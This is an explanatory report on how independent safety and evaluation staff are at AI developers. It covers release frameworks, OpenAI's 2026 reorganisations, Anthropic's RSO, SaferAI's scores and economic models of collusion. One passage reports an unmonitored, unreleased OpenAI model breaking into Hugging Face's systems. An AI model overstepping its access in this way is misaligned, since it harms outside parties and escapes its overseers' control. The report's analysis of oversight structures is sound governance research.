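# The independence of internal safety and evaluation staff at AI developers

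## Who checks an AI model before release, and what a manager controls

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models and sell access to them. Before a new model goes on sale, some of the company's safety and evaluation staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as guiding someone with basic training through making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Others judge whether the protections around the model are strong enough, or advise the company's leaders on whether to release it.

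Internal evaluators work for the company whose product they examine. The managers in their reporting line appoint, pay and assess them, and can dismiss them. Somewhere up that line there is usually someone whom the company judges on getting the model out, such as an executive responsible for releasing products or a research leader with a model to finish. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to examine, report what they find and press the point without a penalty from the people whose work they examined. Banks have long faced the question of how much independence is possible inside such a reporting line, but it is fairly new in AI.

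Developers mostly wrote the rules for this testing themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which abilities it considers dangerous and what must be in place before training or release continues. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary. Laws have begun to require such documents, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet requirements in California and the European Union.

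### From a trained model to a release

OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lays out the sequence most clearly. Some details may change, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. They use the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI conducts "deep dives", in which human experts try to get harmful help from the model or outside specialists run laboratory studies. The results go into a Capabilities Report,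 which goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company.

The SAG then judges whether the model has crossed either of OpenAI's two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical creates an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well. Test scores alone don't decide the judgement, because the SAG also considers how good the tests were. When OpenAI assessed its model Astra in the summer of 2026, for example, it first thought that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was Critical. Astra was the company's first model at that level, and the finding led to stronger safeguards.

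The SAG then judges the safeguards. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could occur, matches each to a protection (training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, restricting access), and gives evidence that the protection works and an estimate of the remaining risk. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose different conditions. OpenAI asks it to keep such demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

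OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations to what the company calls OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to release the model and may accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the SAG's participation, so the SAG cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

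Anthropic bases the work on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months and which covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing the board, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

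Safety and evaluation staff run the tests, write most of what the decision-makers read, and advise on the release. But the RSO, a senior safety official, shares in the release decision, and the SAG has the final say on some preliminary matters, such as whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework.

"Before release" now also covers more than the last few weeks before launch. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, OpenAI distinguishes three stages: research, when a model stays in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, when OpenAI's own staff use it; and external deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. If that becomes normal practice, evaluators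 will delay research leaders about as often as they delay product launches.

### What the reporting line controls

An evaluator's managers decide who joins her team, what she earns and whether she is promoted. They also set the team's budget, its share of the company's computing power, how long it has to run tests, which versions of a model it can access and, to some extent, who sees the results.

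Hiring, pay and promotion make people think about what their boss wants, and this applies to committee members too. OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's chair and members, can renew the members' one-year terms, and receives the SAG's advice.

Control over budget, computing power, time and access is less personal, because it limits what anyone can discover. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, which nobody was monitoring, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then made a new kind of monitoring compulsory on its most capable training runs, increasing the computing they need by roughly 20%. A safety team can ask for a measure like that, but it could not approve so much extra computing on a company's largest runs by itself.

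The time allowed for testing is harder to judge from outside. When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, the news site The Decoder noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, responded that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation may well make up for much of the lost time in tests that a computer can run and score, but it probably would not speed up a laboratory study.

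ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the access that OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators during November 2026. Depending on what they need, they get saved copies of models from different points in training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents, and conversations with the engineers responsible. An employee may have all of this routinely, or may have only the finished model and limited time to test it. A proper test also requires a version of the model that refuses almost nothing, which somebody may first have to make as a separate variant.

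Company rules can limit a manager's control over who sees a result. OpenAI employees may ask for a summary of test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive material. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Both promises cover material that has already been passed some way up the company, so nobody would learn through either one about a result that had been left out of a draft.

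The manager who sets an evaluator's tasks and writes her appraisal need not be the person or body to whom she answers for her findings. Internal audit, the unit in many large companies that checks whether risk controls work, is the standard example of this separation. Its staff are employees with a head of department, but the unit is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually to its audit committee, as Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. An OpenAI evaluator has only part of this separation. Her results go to the SAG, whoever her manager is, but the SAG consists of company leaders and answers to the chief executive. Where the body that reads the findings has no say over pay or promotion, the evaluator answers to both that body and her manager, but only her manager can reward her.

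### Where an evaluation team falls in the three lines model

The three lines model is auditors' standard scheme for dividing up the work of managing and checking risks. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied it to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line is the people who run an activity and manage its risks, which at an AI developer means research leads and product managers. The second line, which usually includes the risk management and compliance departments, supports them with expertise and monitors and challenges how they handle risk. Both of these lines belong to management. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

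A team that tests other people's models and disputes their safety claims looks like second line by function. It moves closer to first line when it also builds the safeguards, or when a research group employs it to improve the model it is testing. Schuett draws a similar boundary for lawyers, who are first line if they are responsible for compliance and second line if they only advise. In 2022, before the large developers had published safety frameworks, he doubted that technical safety teams should be given second-line duties, because they rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management. That probably describes them less well now that a committee like the SAG has been given this responsibility in writing. An evaluation team can't be third line as long as it answers to management, even if it reports to the chief executive instead of a product executive.

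The model describes roles, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it makes organisations safer. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors that he cites, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but its popularity is not evidence that it reduces risk. He also reports two criticisms from banking that apply directly to AI evaluators. Second-line staff can adopt the risk attitudes of the profit-seeking staff they work closely with, and they may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

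### Finding, reporting, acting

For a dangerous property of a model to change a release decision, somebody has to find it, somebody has to report it, and somebody with authority has to act on the report. Independence can fail at any of these steps, and a chain of conditional probabilities gives the chance that all three go well:

P(acted on) = P(found) × P(reported, if found) × P(acted on, if reported)

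If each step has a made-up value of 0.8, the product is about 0.51, so a company that does fairly well at every step would still miss almost half of its problems. The steps also affect one another. An evaluator who has seen two clear reports lead to no action may soften the third or search less thoroughly.

Suppose that, a week before a launch, an evaluator sees the new model complete a hacking task that no earlier model has managed. She wants to repeat the test forty times, which would take three days and a lot of computing power. Her manager, who is responsible for the launch date, says that neither is available. He hasn't hidden anything, but without more runs her result may never become a finding. In a second case, she gets the forty runs, but her manager reads the draft, calls the result preliminary and moves it to an appendix. He could be right, since strange results do sometimes come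 from a broken test, but his responsibility for the launch date makes him a poor judge of that. In a third case, the chief executive receives a clear account of the result and releases the model anyway. This case is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because accepting some risk is part of the chief executive's job under OpenAI's framework, and only the reasons for the decision would show whether the company seriously weighed the finding.

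The evaluator can go around her manager in several ways. Taking the result to his superior or to the head of safety is escalation, which uses the company's ordinary channels to reach a higher or different decision-maker. Reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger through a protected company channel outside the chain of managers is internal whistleblowing. For example, if the manager had deleted the forty runs from the report, she could have used OpenAI's policy that lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of the framework.

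Recusal would mean that a manager with a stake in the launch withdraws from handling the result, either by choice or because someone makes him. Rerouting means that an employee's report goes to someone else because the manager who would usually receive it is implicated, and this can happen without his knowing that the report exists. Anthropic has a rule that roughly resembles rerouting. Staff who suspect a breach of its policy can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If the report concerns the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, but the rule doesn't state that the RSO will be excluded.

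## Where safety and evaluation staff report at the main AI developers

Outsiders can follow OpenAI's reporting line for safety and evaluation staff better than any other developer's, because the company has changed it often and reporters have covered the changes closely. As of August 2026, the people who lead its work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI that improves itself report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Anthropic has published more about who decides on a release than about who manages its evaluators. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI give even less detail in their safety frameworks.

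### OpenAI up to 2025

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned, and the company moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. The reporter Aaron Holmes wrote at the time that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure, partly because it appeared to give more power to the chief executive, Sam Altman.

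The Preparedness team's work was closer to evaluation. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023 and gave it the job of tracking and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, led it until July 2024, when OpenAI gave him a bigger role in the research organisation. Altman described the handover to two other managers as "part of unifying our safety work", according to The Star's *OpenAI assigns new project to AI safety leader Madry in revamp* (2024). A former senior employee, alarmed by the change, told Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but it suggests that an evaluator's influence can depend on standing with colleagues as well as place in the organisation chart.

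One of the two managers, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job in the spring of 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Preparedness team's work had therefore already been spread out once by August 2026, when newspapers and OpenAI argued about whether the team still existed.

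### The reorganisations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team and reassigned its seven employees, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most things people can, benefits everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August. The change probably mattered little to evaluators, because promoting a mission is a different job from testing models before release.

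The change in March mattered more. The Information reported that Altman told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centres. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, safety moved to the research organisation under Chen, and security moved to the scaling organisation under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. A newsletter's summary is weak evidence for where the teams went, but it is consistent with Chen announcing the safety teams' new boss in July.

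In July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, told staff that he was leaving. His work had included the evaluations for dangerous abilities. Chen set out the new arrangement in a memo, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report by Wired. The safety teams would report to Glaese, who had been a vice president of research and head of alignment, the work of getting models to behave as their developers intend. Her new title added safety to research. Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. The memo, as relayed, does not name Glaese's own manager, but the Substack commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* identifies him as Chen.

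Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of Preparedness at that point. He was Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded his team at the end of July and given its responsibilities to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity. Scandinaro moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

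OpenAI disputed the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes both the original story and the company's reply of 18 August, in which a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the research leaders for the separate risks all report to Jain, by then "our head of safety". In both accounts, different people now lead the work on different risks, and the dispute is over whether they still make up a team. For an evaluator, it matters more in practice who compares the risks with one another and notices when a model is worrying in several areas at once. On OpenAI's account, that would have to be Jain or someone working for her.

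The year's changes put more managers between evaluators and the chief executive. Before March, Altman oversaw the safety teams directly. By August, a worrying cybersecurity result would go from the research leader for cybersecurity to Jain, Glaese and Chen in turn before it reached Altman through the ordinary reporting line. Each of them could add helpful context or soften the result. Altman's direct oversight may not have been close, since he gave it up to make time for other work, and a manager with more time might serve evaluators better. But he or his designate makes the release decisions, and the safety teams no longer report directly to him.

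### Chen's reasons and the critics' answer

Chen gave two reasons for the July reorganisation. In the memo he wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter, so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to Wired he said that safety work should be integrated with the development of frontier models, the most advanced ones, and should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

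If a safety team in a separate part of the company first sees a model three weeks before launch, it can spend much of that time getting access, learning how the model was trained and finding the right engineer to ask. A team that works alongside the researchers can start while the model is still training, when problems are easier to fix. This matters more when release cycles are shorter.

Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less independence and "less leverage to delay or block a product" than one that reports separately, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Involving evaluators earlier doesn't help much if the person in charge wants to hear that the model is ready.

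Chen's reasons and the critics' objection are compatible, because integration could well let evaluators find more problems while making it harder for them to insist on a delay. Chen's argument is strongest on timing and coordination. Glaese is responsible for both safety and research staff, and Chen doesn't explain, in the passages that reporters have quoted, what would happen if her safety staff wanted to hold back a model that her research staff had finished. The shorter release cycles he cites as a reason for integration also make that conflict more likely, because they leave less time for disagreement.

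The Next Web gives another argument in favor of OpenAI splitting up its preparedness work. Colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them, and the team's assessments may come from people who work at some distance from the models. Assigning biological risk and cybersecurity to the teams that build the systems brings the analysis closer to the engineering. The article also notes that in August, after these changes, OpenAI slowed down its next model because of the model's cybersecurity abilities. The new structure therefore did not prevent restraint in that case, although OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision.

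### Research leadership and product leadership

Chen is a research leader at OpenAI, and Brockman is responsible for products, including ChatGPT. Brockman took on the product responsibilities during Fidji Simo's medical leave and kept them when she stepped down as chief executive of applications in July. In March, an organisation chart by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy described him as reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code. By August he was meeting customers and rebuilding the leadership team ahead of an expected stock market listing, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. OpenAI's evaluators therefore work under Chen, whose organisation makes the models, while Brockman runs the business that sells them.

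How much that separation protects them depends on what they find. If they conclude that a new model has reached OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity, a delay to add safeguards would hurt Brockman's sales most directly. Chen would also want the model out, but the finding would not embarrass him, since it shows that his researchers have built a very capable model. He has more to lose from a finding of Critical, which could hold up a training run. If the evaluators find that users can easily get around the model's refusals, they are criticising work that Chen's own organisation probably did.

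A research leader has fairly little reason to play down what a model can do, but more reason to play down weaknesses in its safeguards or dangers that arise during training. A product executive is likely to dislike nearly any finding that delays a launch, but problems confined to training matter less to him until they affect the launch date.

Research leaders also tend to control what evaluators need, such as saved copies of the model, the time of the engineers who trained it, and computing power. Chen can provide or withhold these more easily than a product executive could, and he is better placed to understand a technical result.

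Safety staff who report to research leadership are probably better placed to find problems than those who report to product leadership, but only slightly better placed to stop a release. Chen linked the pace of training to the pace of releases in his memo, and he spoke of safety staff shaping "product and launch decisions", so OpenAI evidently doesn't treat research as separate from the launch schedule. This judgment about reporting lines is based on the two leaders' incentives, and a comparison of OpenAI's evaluations before and after July could overturn it.

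The security staff who protect OpenAI's models from theft may now work under the executive with the most direct interest in selling those models. This is the case if they were still in Brockman's scaling organisation when he permanently took over products.

### What the Safety Advisory Group can decide

Evaluation results reach the company's leadership through the SAG as well as through the reporting line of Jain, Glaese and Chen. The SAG decides a few preliminary questions itself, but it can only advise on release.

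OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations to leadership, but its influence in practice may be greater than that suggests. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including the decisions about which safeguards were necessary. The SAG's recommendations work much like decisions if leadership nearly always accepts them, but the group has little power if leadership accepts them only when they are convenient. An outsider would need a record of the disagreements to tell which is closer to the truth.

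The spokesperson said the committee's one-year terms were meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". That is a sensible aim in a field that changes quickly. But members who want to stay must seek reappointment every year from the people they advise, and if a member opposed a popular launch, OpenAI could let her term end without having to dismiss her.

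OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't name the SAG's members, which makes the committee's independence hard to assess. Members from the legal or security departments might give evaluators a hearing outside research. But if most members work for Chen, evaluators who use the second route would still be going to people with the same boss. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, and it isn't publicly clear who chairs the committee now.

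In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee on risk (the SAG), the highest score among twelve developers. They gave it 50% for having someone who can challenge management, and noted that leadership can go ahead without the committee.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has more formal authority than the SAG. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy in effect from May 2025, the RSO's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and overseeing the policy's implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it three more times by the end of May, according to the changelog on the policy's page (Anthropic, 2023). The RSO still shares the release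 decision with the chief executive.

An evaluator who needs more computing power or time usually has to ask a manager who has other uses for them. At Anthropic, a senior executive had a written duty to ensure that the work required by the policy got enough of both. The duty gave evaluators someone to ask, though it didn't guarantee that he would side with them.

Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in October 2024. The RSO's name isn't in the log of changes, so it is unclear from the log whether he still has both jobs. As a research leader, a chief science officer has a large stake in the models that the RSO has to approve, but is also likely to understand the evidence and have the standing to block a model. A full-time risk officer from outside research would have less of a conflict of interest but might be easier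 for colleagues to overrule.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for the role, by far the highest score for an executive risk officer, but they couldn't tell whether it belongs to the first or the second of the three lines. Approving a training run is first-line work because it is part of running the activity, while checking that the company has assessed the run properly is second-line work. The RSO appears to do both, so he has to check decisions he helped make.

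Anthropic's published rules for release decisions describe who assesses a model, who looks for weaknesses in the assessment and who decides. They leave out who manages the evaluators day to day, sets their pay and writes their appraisals. That could be the RSO, another research leader or somebody else.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

For the other four developers, the frameworks are the best public evidence of who decides. As Stelling and colleagues describe them, none links the staff who run the tests to a named manager.

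In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind named three councils that could take part in governance: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Version 3.0 replaced these names with "appropriate governance function". Outsiders can no longer tell from the framework which council would review a dangerous result, or whether it would advise or decide, though the councils may still do the same work.

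In its framework, Meta mentions a leadership team and contributions from company leaders in several disciplines. It brings in outside experts "where relevant" but describes no standing group whose job is to challenge a decision. It sets out fairly clearly how it decides whether to release or hold back a model, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for that.

Microsoft comes closest to naming who is responsible for risk. It delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives and has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, although its framework doesn't clearly define that officer's responsibilities. It also places the framework under the company's ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear whether the auditors would examine the AI risks or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

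Very little information is available about xAI. The company received 10% for its rules on decisions to proceed and 0% for structured reporting of risks to senior management or the board. Its framework partly addresses who is responsible for which risks, but gives few details.

| Developer | Who manages safety and evaluation staff | Who advises on release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saachi Jain, under Mia Glaese and Mark Chen (August 2026) | The SAG | The chief executive or a designate |
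| Anthropic | Not set out in its policy | Internal experts and reviewers | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Google DeepMind | Not set out in its framework | An unnamed "governance function", which may advise or decide | Unclear |
| Meta | Not set out in its framework | Company leaders from several disciplines, sometimes with outside experts | A leadership team |
| Microsoft | Not set out in its framework | Unclear | Designated senior executives |
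| xAI | Not set out in its framework | Unclear | Unclear |

Gaps in the table mean that a company's framework omits the information, though its evaluators presumably have managers. An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who her manager is, but for five of the six companies, an outsider can't learn this from the framework, which is supposed to explain how the company handles dangerous models.

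### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that has previously rated AI companies' risk management. They published their scores in December 2025 and have since revised the paper. They assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and compared them with established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

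They turned that practice into 65 weighted criteria in four groups. The groups, which count equally towards the total, cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each framework received a score on each criterion, making 780 scores in all. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the practice, 25% means it gives limited information, 75% means it gives substantial detail with minor gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "may consider". One researcher made the first assessment of governance and another did the rest, and two colleagues then checked all the scores for consistency.

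Total scores were low, ranging from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for governance was 20%. The median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, since eight of the twelve companies scored zero. Anthropic scored 75% on this measure, and Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for roughly similar roles.

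OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for a board committee that oversees risk, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less.

| Developer | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
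| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |

No company combines the stronger arrangements. OpenAI has a board committee but no dedicated risk officer, Anthropic has a risk officer but no board committee, and Microsoft has the strongest provisions on internal audit. A company that copied the best provision on every governance criterion would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem is mostly that AI companies haven't adopted known practices, because banks and nuclear operators worked out how to set up risk officers and board committees long ago. They add that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to make ambitious commitments, since they face less pressure to carry them out.

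These scores are for documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its document. OpenAI scored 0% for an executive risk officer, but it had a head of safety systems throughout 2025 and hired a new head of Preparedness early in 2026. Neither job is quite what the criterion describes, but senior people at OpenAI did work on risk. xAI, by contrast, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally publishes them.

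The criteria also measure whether a company has committed to a practice, not whether the practice is good. A timid committee can earn the same 90% as one that regularly delays launches. The researchers had to use judgement to choose between scores such as 25% and 50%. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which finished third. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them. Anthropic's scores are for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

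A company's rating can depend heavily on which evidence the assessors use. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta had made more explicit promises but scored much lower when assessors counted other safety work.

The scores are least informative about whom safety staff report to. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive gave up direct oversight of the safety teams, and the company placed them under a vice president who also runs research and divided preparedness work among several leaders. OpenAI received its best governance scores for the SAG and the board committee, and none of these changes required it to revise its framework's text on either body.

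## Theoretical arguments for separating safety staff and for integrating them

Since the 1980s, economists have modeled supervisors who depend on the people they supervise, mostly in factories, on company boards and on trading floors. Some of these models support OpenAI's critics, who want safety staff to report separately from research. Others support Mark Chen's case for integrating the two. None of the main models is about AI, so their relevance depends on whether their assumptions hold for people who test AI systems.

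### Why a dependent supervisor hides bad news

The classic argument for separation is about collusion. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986) describes a firm with an owner, a worker and a supervisor who watches the worker. The worker's output is x = θ + e, where θ is the conditions he works in and e is his effort. The owner sees only x. The worker knows whether conditions are easy or hard, and the supervisor sometimes gets proof of which they are.

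When conditions are easy, the worker wants the owner to think they are hard, so that he can produce a respectable output with little effort. If this deception is worth G to him, he can offer the supervisor up to G to keep quiet. She can hide proof that conditions are easy but can't forge any, so the owner has to pay her at least G to report it. The owner could instead reduce G by changing the worker's contract, but that gives the worker less reason to work hard. The owner doesn't have to pay her extra to report news that the worker wants reported, since nobody would pay her to hide it. Tirole concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce both supervision and communication inside an organisation.

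At an AI developer, the research leader corresponds to the worker, the evaluator to the supervisor, and the proof to a test result that would delay the AI model. In Tirole's model, the worker pays the bribe himself and the owner sets the supervisor's pay. The evaluator is in a worse position in one respect, because a research leader who manages evaluators has a say in their pay and promotion. He can reward silence with the company's money without anyone proposing a deal. An evaluator will report a problem if the company's reward for reporting, plus the value she places on people knowing about the danger, is greater than the losses her managers can impose on her. Separation works by reducing those losses.

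Harsher penalties for the person under scrutiny can make an evaluator's independence harder to protect. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models shareholders who rely on an auditor's reports about a manager. A heavier punishment raises the bribe the manager is willing to offer, and therefore the cost of keeping the auditor honest. Safety frameworks probably have a similar effect. If a Critical rating can delay a training run, a research leader has more reason to pressure the evaluators than if it only led to a paragraph in a report. A developer that makes its framework stricter may therefore need its evaluators to be more independent than before.

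A supervisor can also collude before there is anything to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include a supervisor who accepts a payment to stop looking, as well as one who misreports what she saw. In the extended model, the owner can ignore the first kind of deal when supervision costs little and is likely to produce information. An automated test that takes an hour fits that description fairly well, but a long investigation by human experts doesn't. An evaluator who wants to avoid a fight can decide that the long investigation isn't necessary, leaving no suppressed result for anyone to discover later.

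These models assume that staff act out of self-interest, but many safety staff took their jobs because they worry about the dangers. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarree (1996) considered a company that can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. Rewards for refusing bribes then go to honest auditors who would have refused anyway, and the company sometimes does better by tolerating some collusion. If most evaluators would report a danger whatever the consequences for themselves, the reporting line does less harm than Tirole's argument suggests. But the managers in that line also decide whom to hire and promote, so the proportion of such evaluators could fall over time.

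### Why people tell an independent watcher less

The argument for integration starts from the fact that monitors often get information from the people they monitor. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) studies company boards, which both advise and monitor the chief executive. If he tells the directors what he knows, they can advise him better, but they can also see more easily when to overrule him.

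In simplified notation, the chief executive shares the information if V > q × L, where V is the value to him of better advice, q is the added chance that well-informed directors will overrule him, and L is what he loses if they do. A more independent board monitors him more closely, which raises q. Beyond a certain level of independence he stops sharing, and the directors have to monitor and advise him without the information they need. For this reason, Adams and Ferreira concluded that a board friendly to management can be the best choice.

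Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a late change to the training data made a model worse at refusing some kinds of request. An evaluator at the table now knows to test for this, which she might never have thought of herself. If the engineer expects the remark to appear in a report that delays the launch, he may not make it, even if he answers every question she asks and gives her every file she requests.

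The V in the formula also shows how an evaluator can get people to talk to her. Engineers have a reason to tell her about a problem if she helps fix it, but they gain very little from telling someone who only files reports.

An evaluator depends less on other people's candour than the board in this model does, because she can test the AI model herself. The more she can learn from her own tests, the less she loses when the researchers stop confiding in her. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) summarises a later model in which directors have a similar option. They can talk to the chief executive or gather information on their own, for instance by going through detailed business data before a meeting. The summary gives OpenAI's brief removal of its chief executive in 2023 as an extreme example of an antagonistic relationship between a board and a chief executive.

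### When an independent risk manager fails

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks believed in separating risk managers from traders. The head of risk management at KfW, a German bank, praised central risk units because "we are not involved at the personal level". Risk managers still failed to restrain traders at several large banks. In *Financial Risk Management* (2009), Landier, Sraer and Thesmar tried to work out when independent risk management stops working.

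In their model, a trader chooses between two assets that are equally valuable on average. Asset 1 is riskier: it pays more if it succeeds and loses more if it fails. A public signal indicates which asset will succeed, and it is right with probability π, which is more than one half. The trader earns g₁ or g₂ if her asset succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, so she leans towards asset 1 even when the signal favours asset 2. A risk manager then approves or blocks the purchase. He earns h₁ or h₂ if the asset succeeds, and he weighs that against a cost of using the bank's capital, which varies. When the signal favours asset 2, the trader follows it if

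π × F(πh₂) × g₂ > (1 − π) × F((1 − π)h₁) × g₁

Each side is the product of the asset's chance of success, the chance that the risk manager approves it (F), and the trader's reward. The risk manager changes the trader's behaviour mostly because the trader expects him to refuse a bad choice and so doesn't propose it.

The condition becomes simpler if the risk manager's costs are spread evenly over a range and he earns the same whichever asset succeeds. The trader then follows the signal as long as g₁/g₂, the ratio of her pay from the risky asset to her pay from the safe one, is less than (π/(1 − π))². Without a risk manager, the limit is π/(1 − π). If the signal is right 70% of the time, a trader whom nobody checks follows it as long as the risky asset pays her less than 2.3 times as much as the safe one. An independent risk manager raises that limit to 5.4. If his own rewards favour the risky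 asset as strongly as hers do, the limit falls back to 2.3, so he brings the bank no benefit.

Independence therefore fails when the trader's pay rises too steeply with success, the risk manager shares in the gains, the risky asset becomes riskier, or information is poor. For example, a signal that is right only 60% of the time lowers the limit under an independent risk manager from 5.4 to 2.25.

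The bank can help by charging a trader more for capital when the trader goes against the signal. Landier and colleagues show that a large enough charge always works in their model, but it has to reflect the real risk. UBS, a Swiss bank that lost heavily in the crisis, admitted that it had passed its cheap funding on to its traders without adjusting the price for how they used it. A developer imposes a similar charge when it requires expensive safeguards for a model its evaluators consider dangerous.

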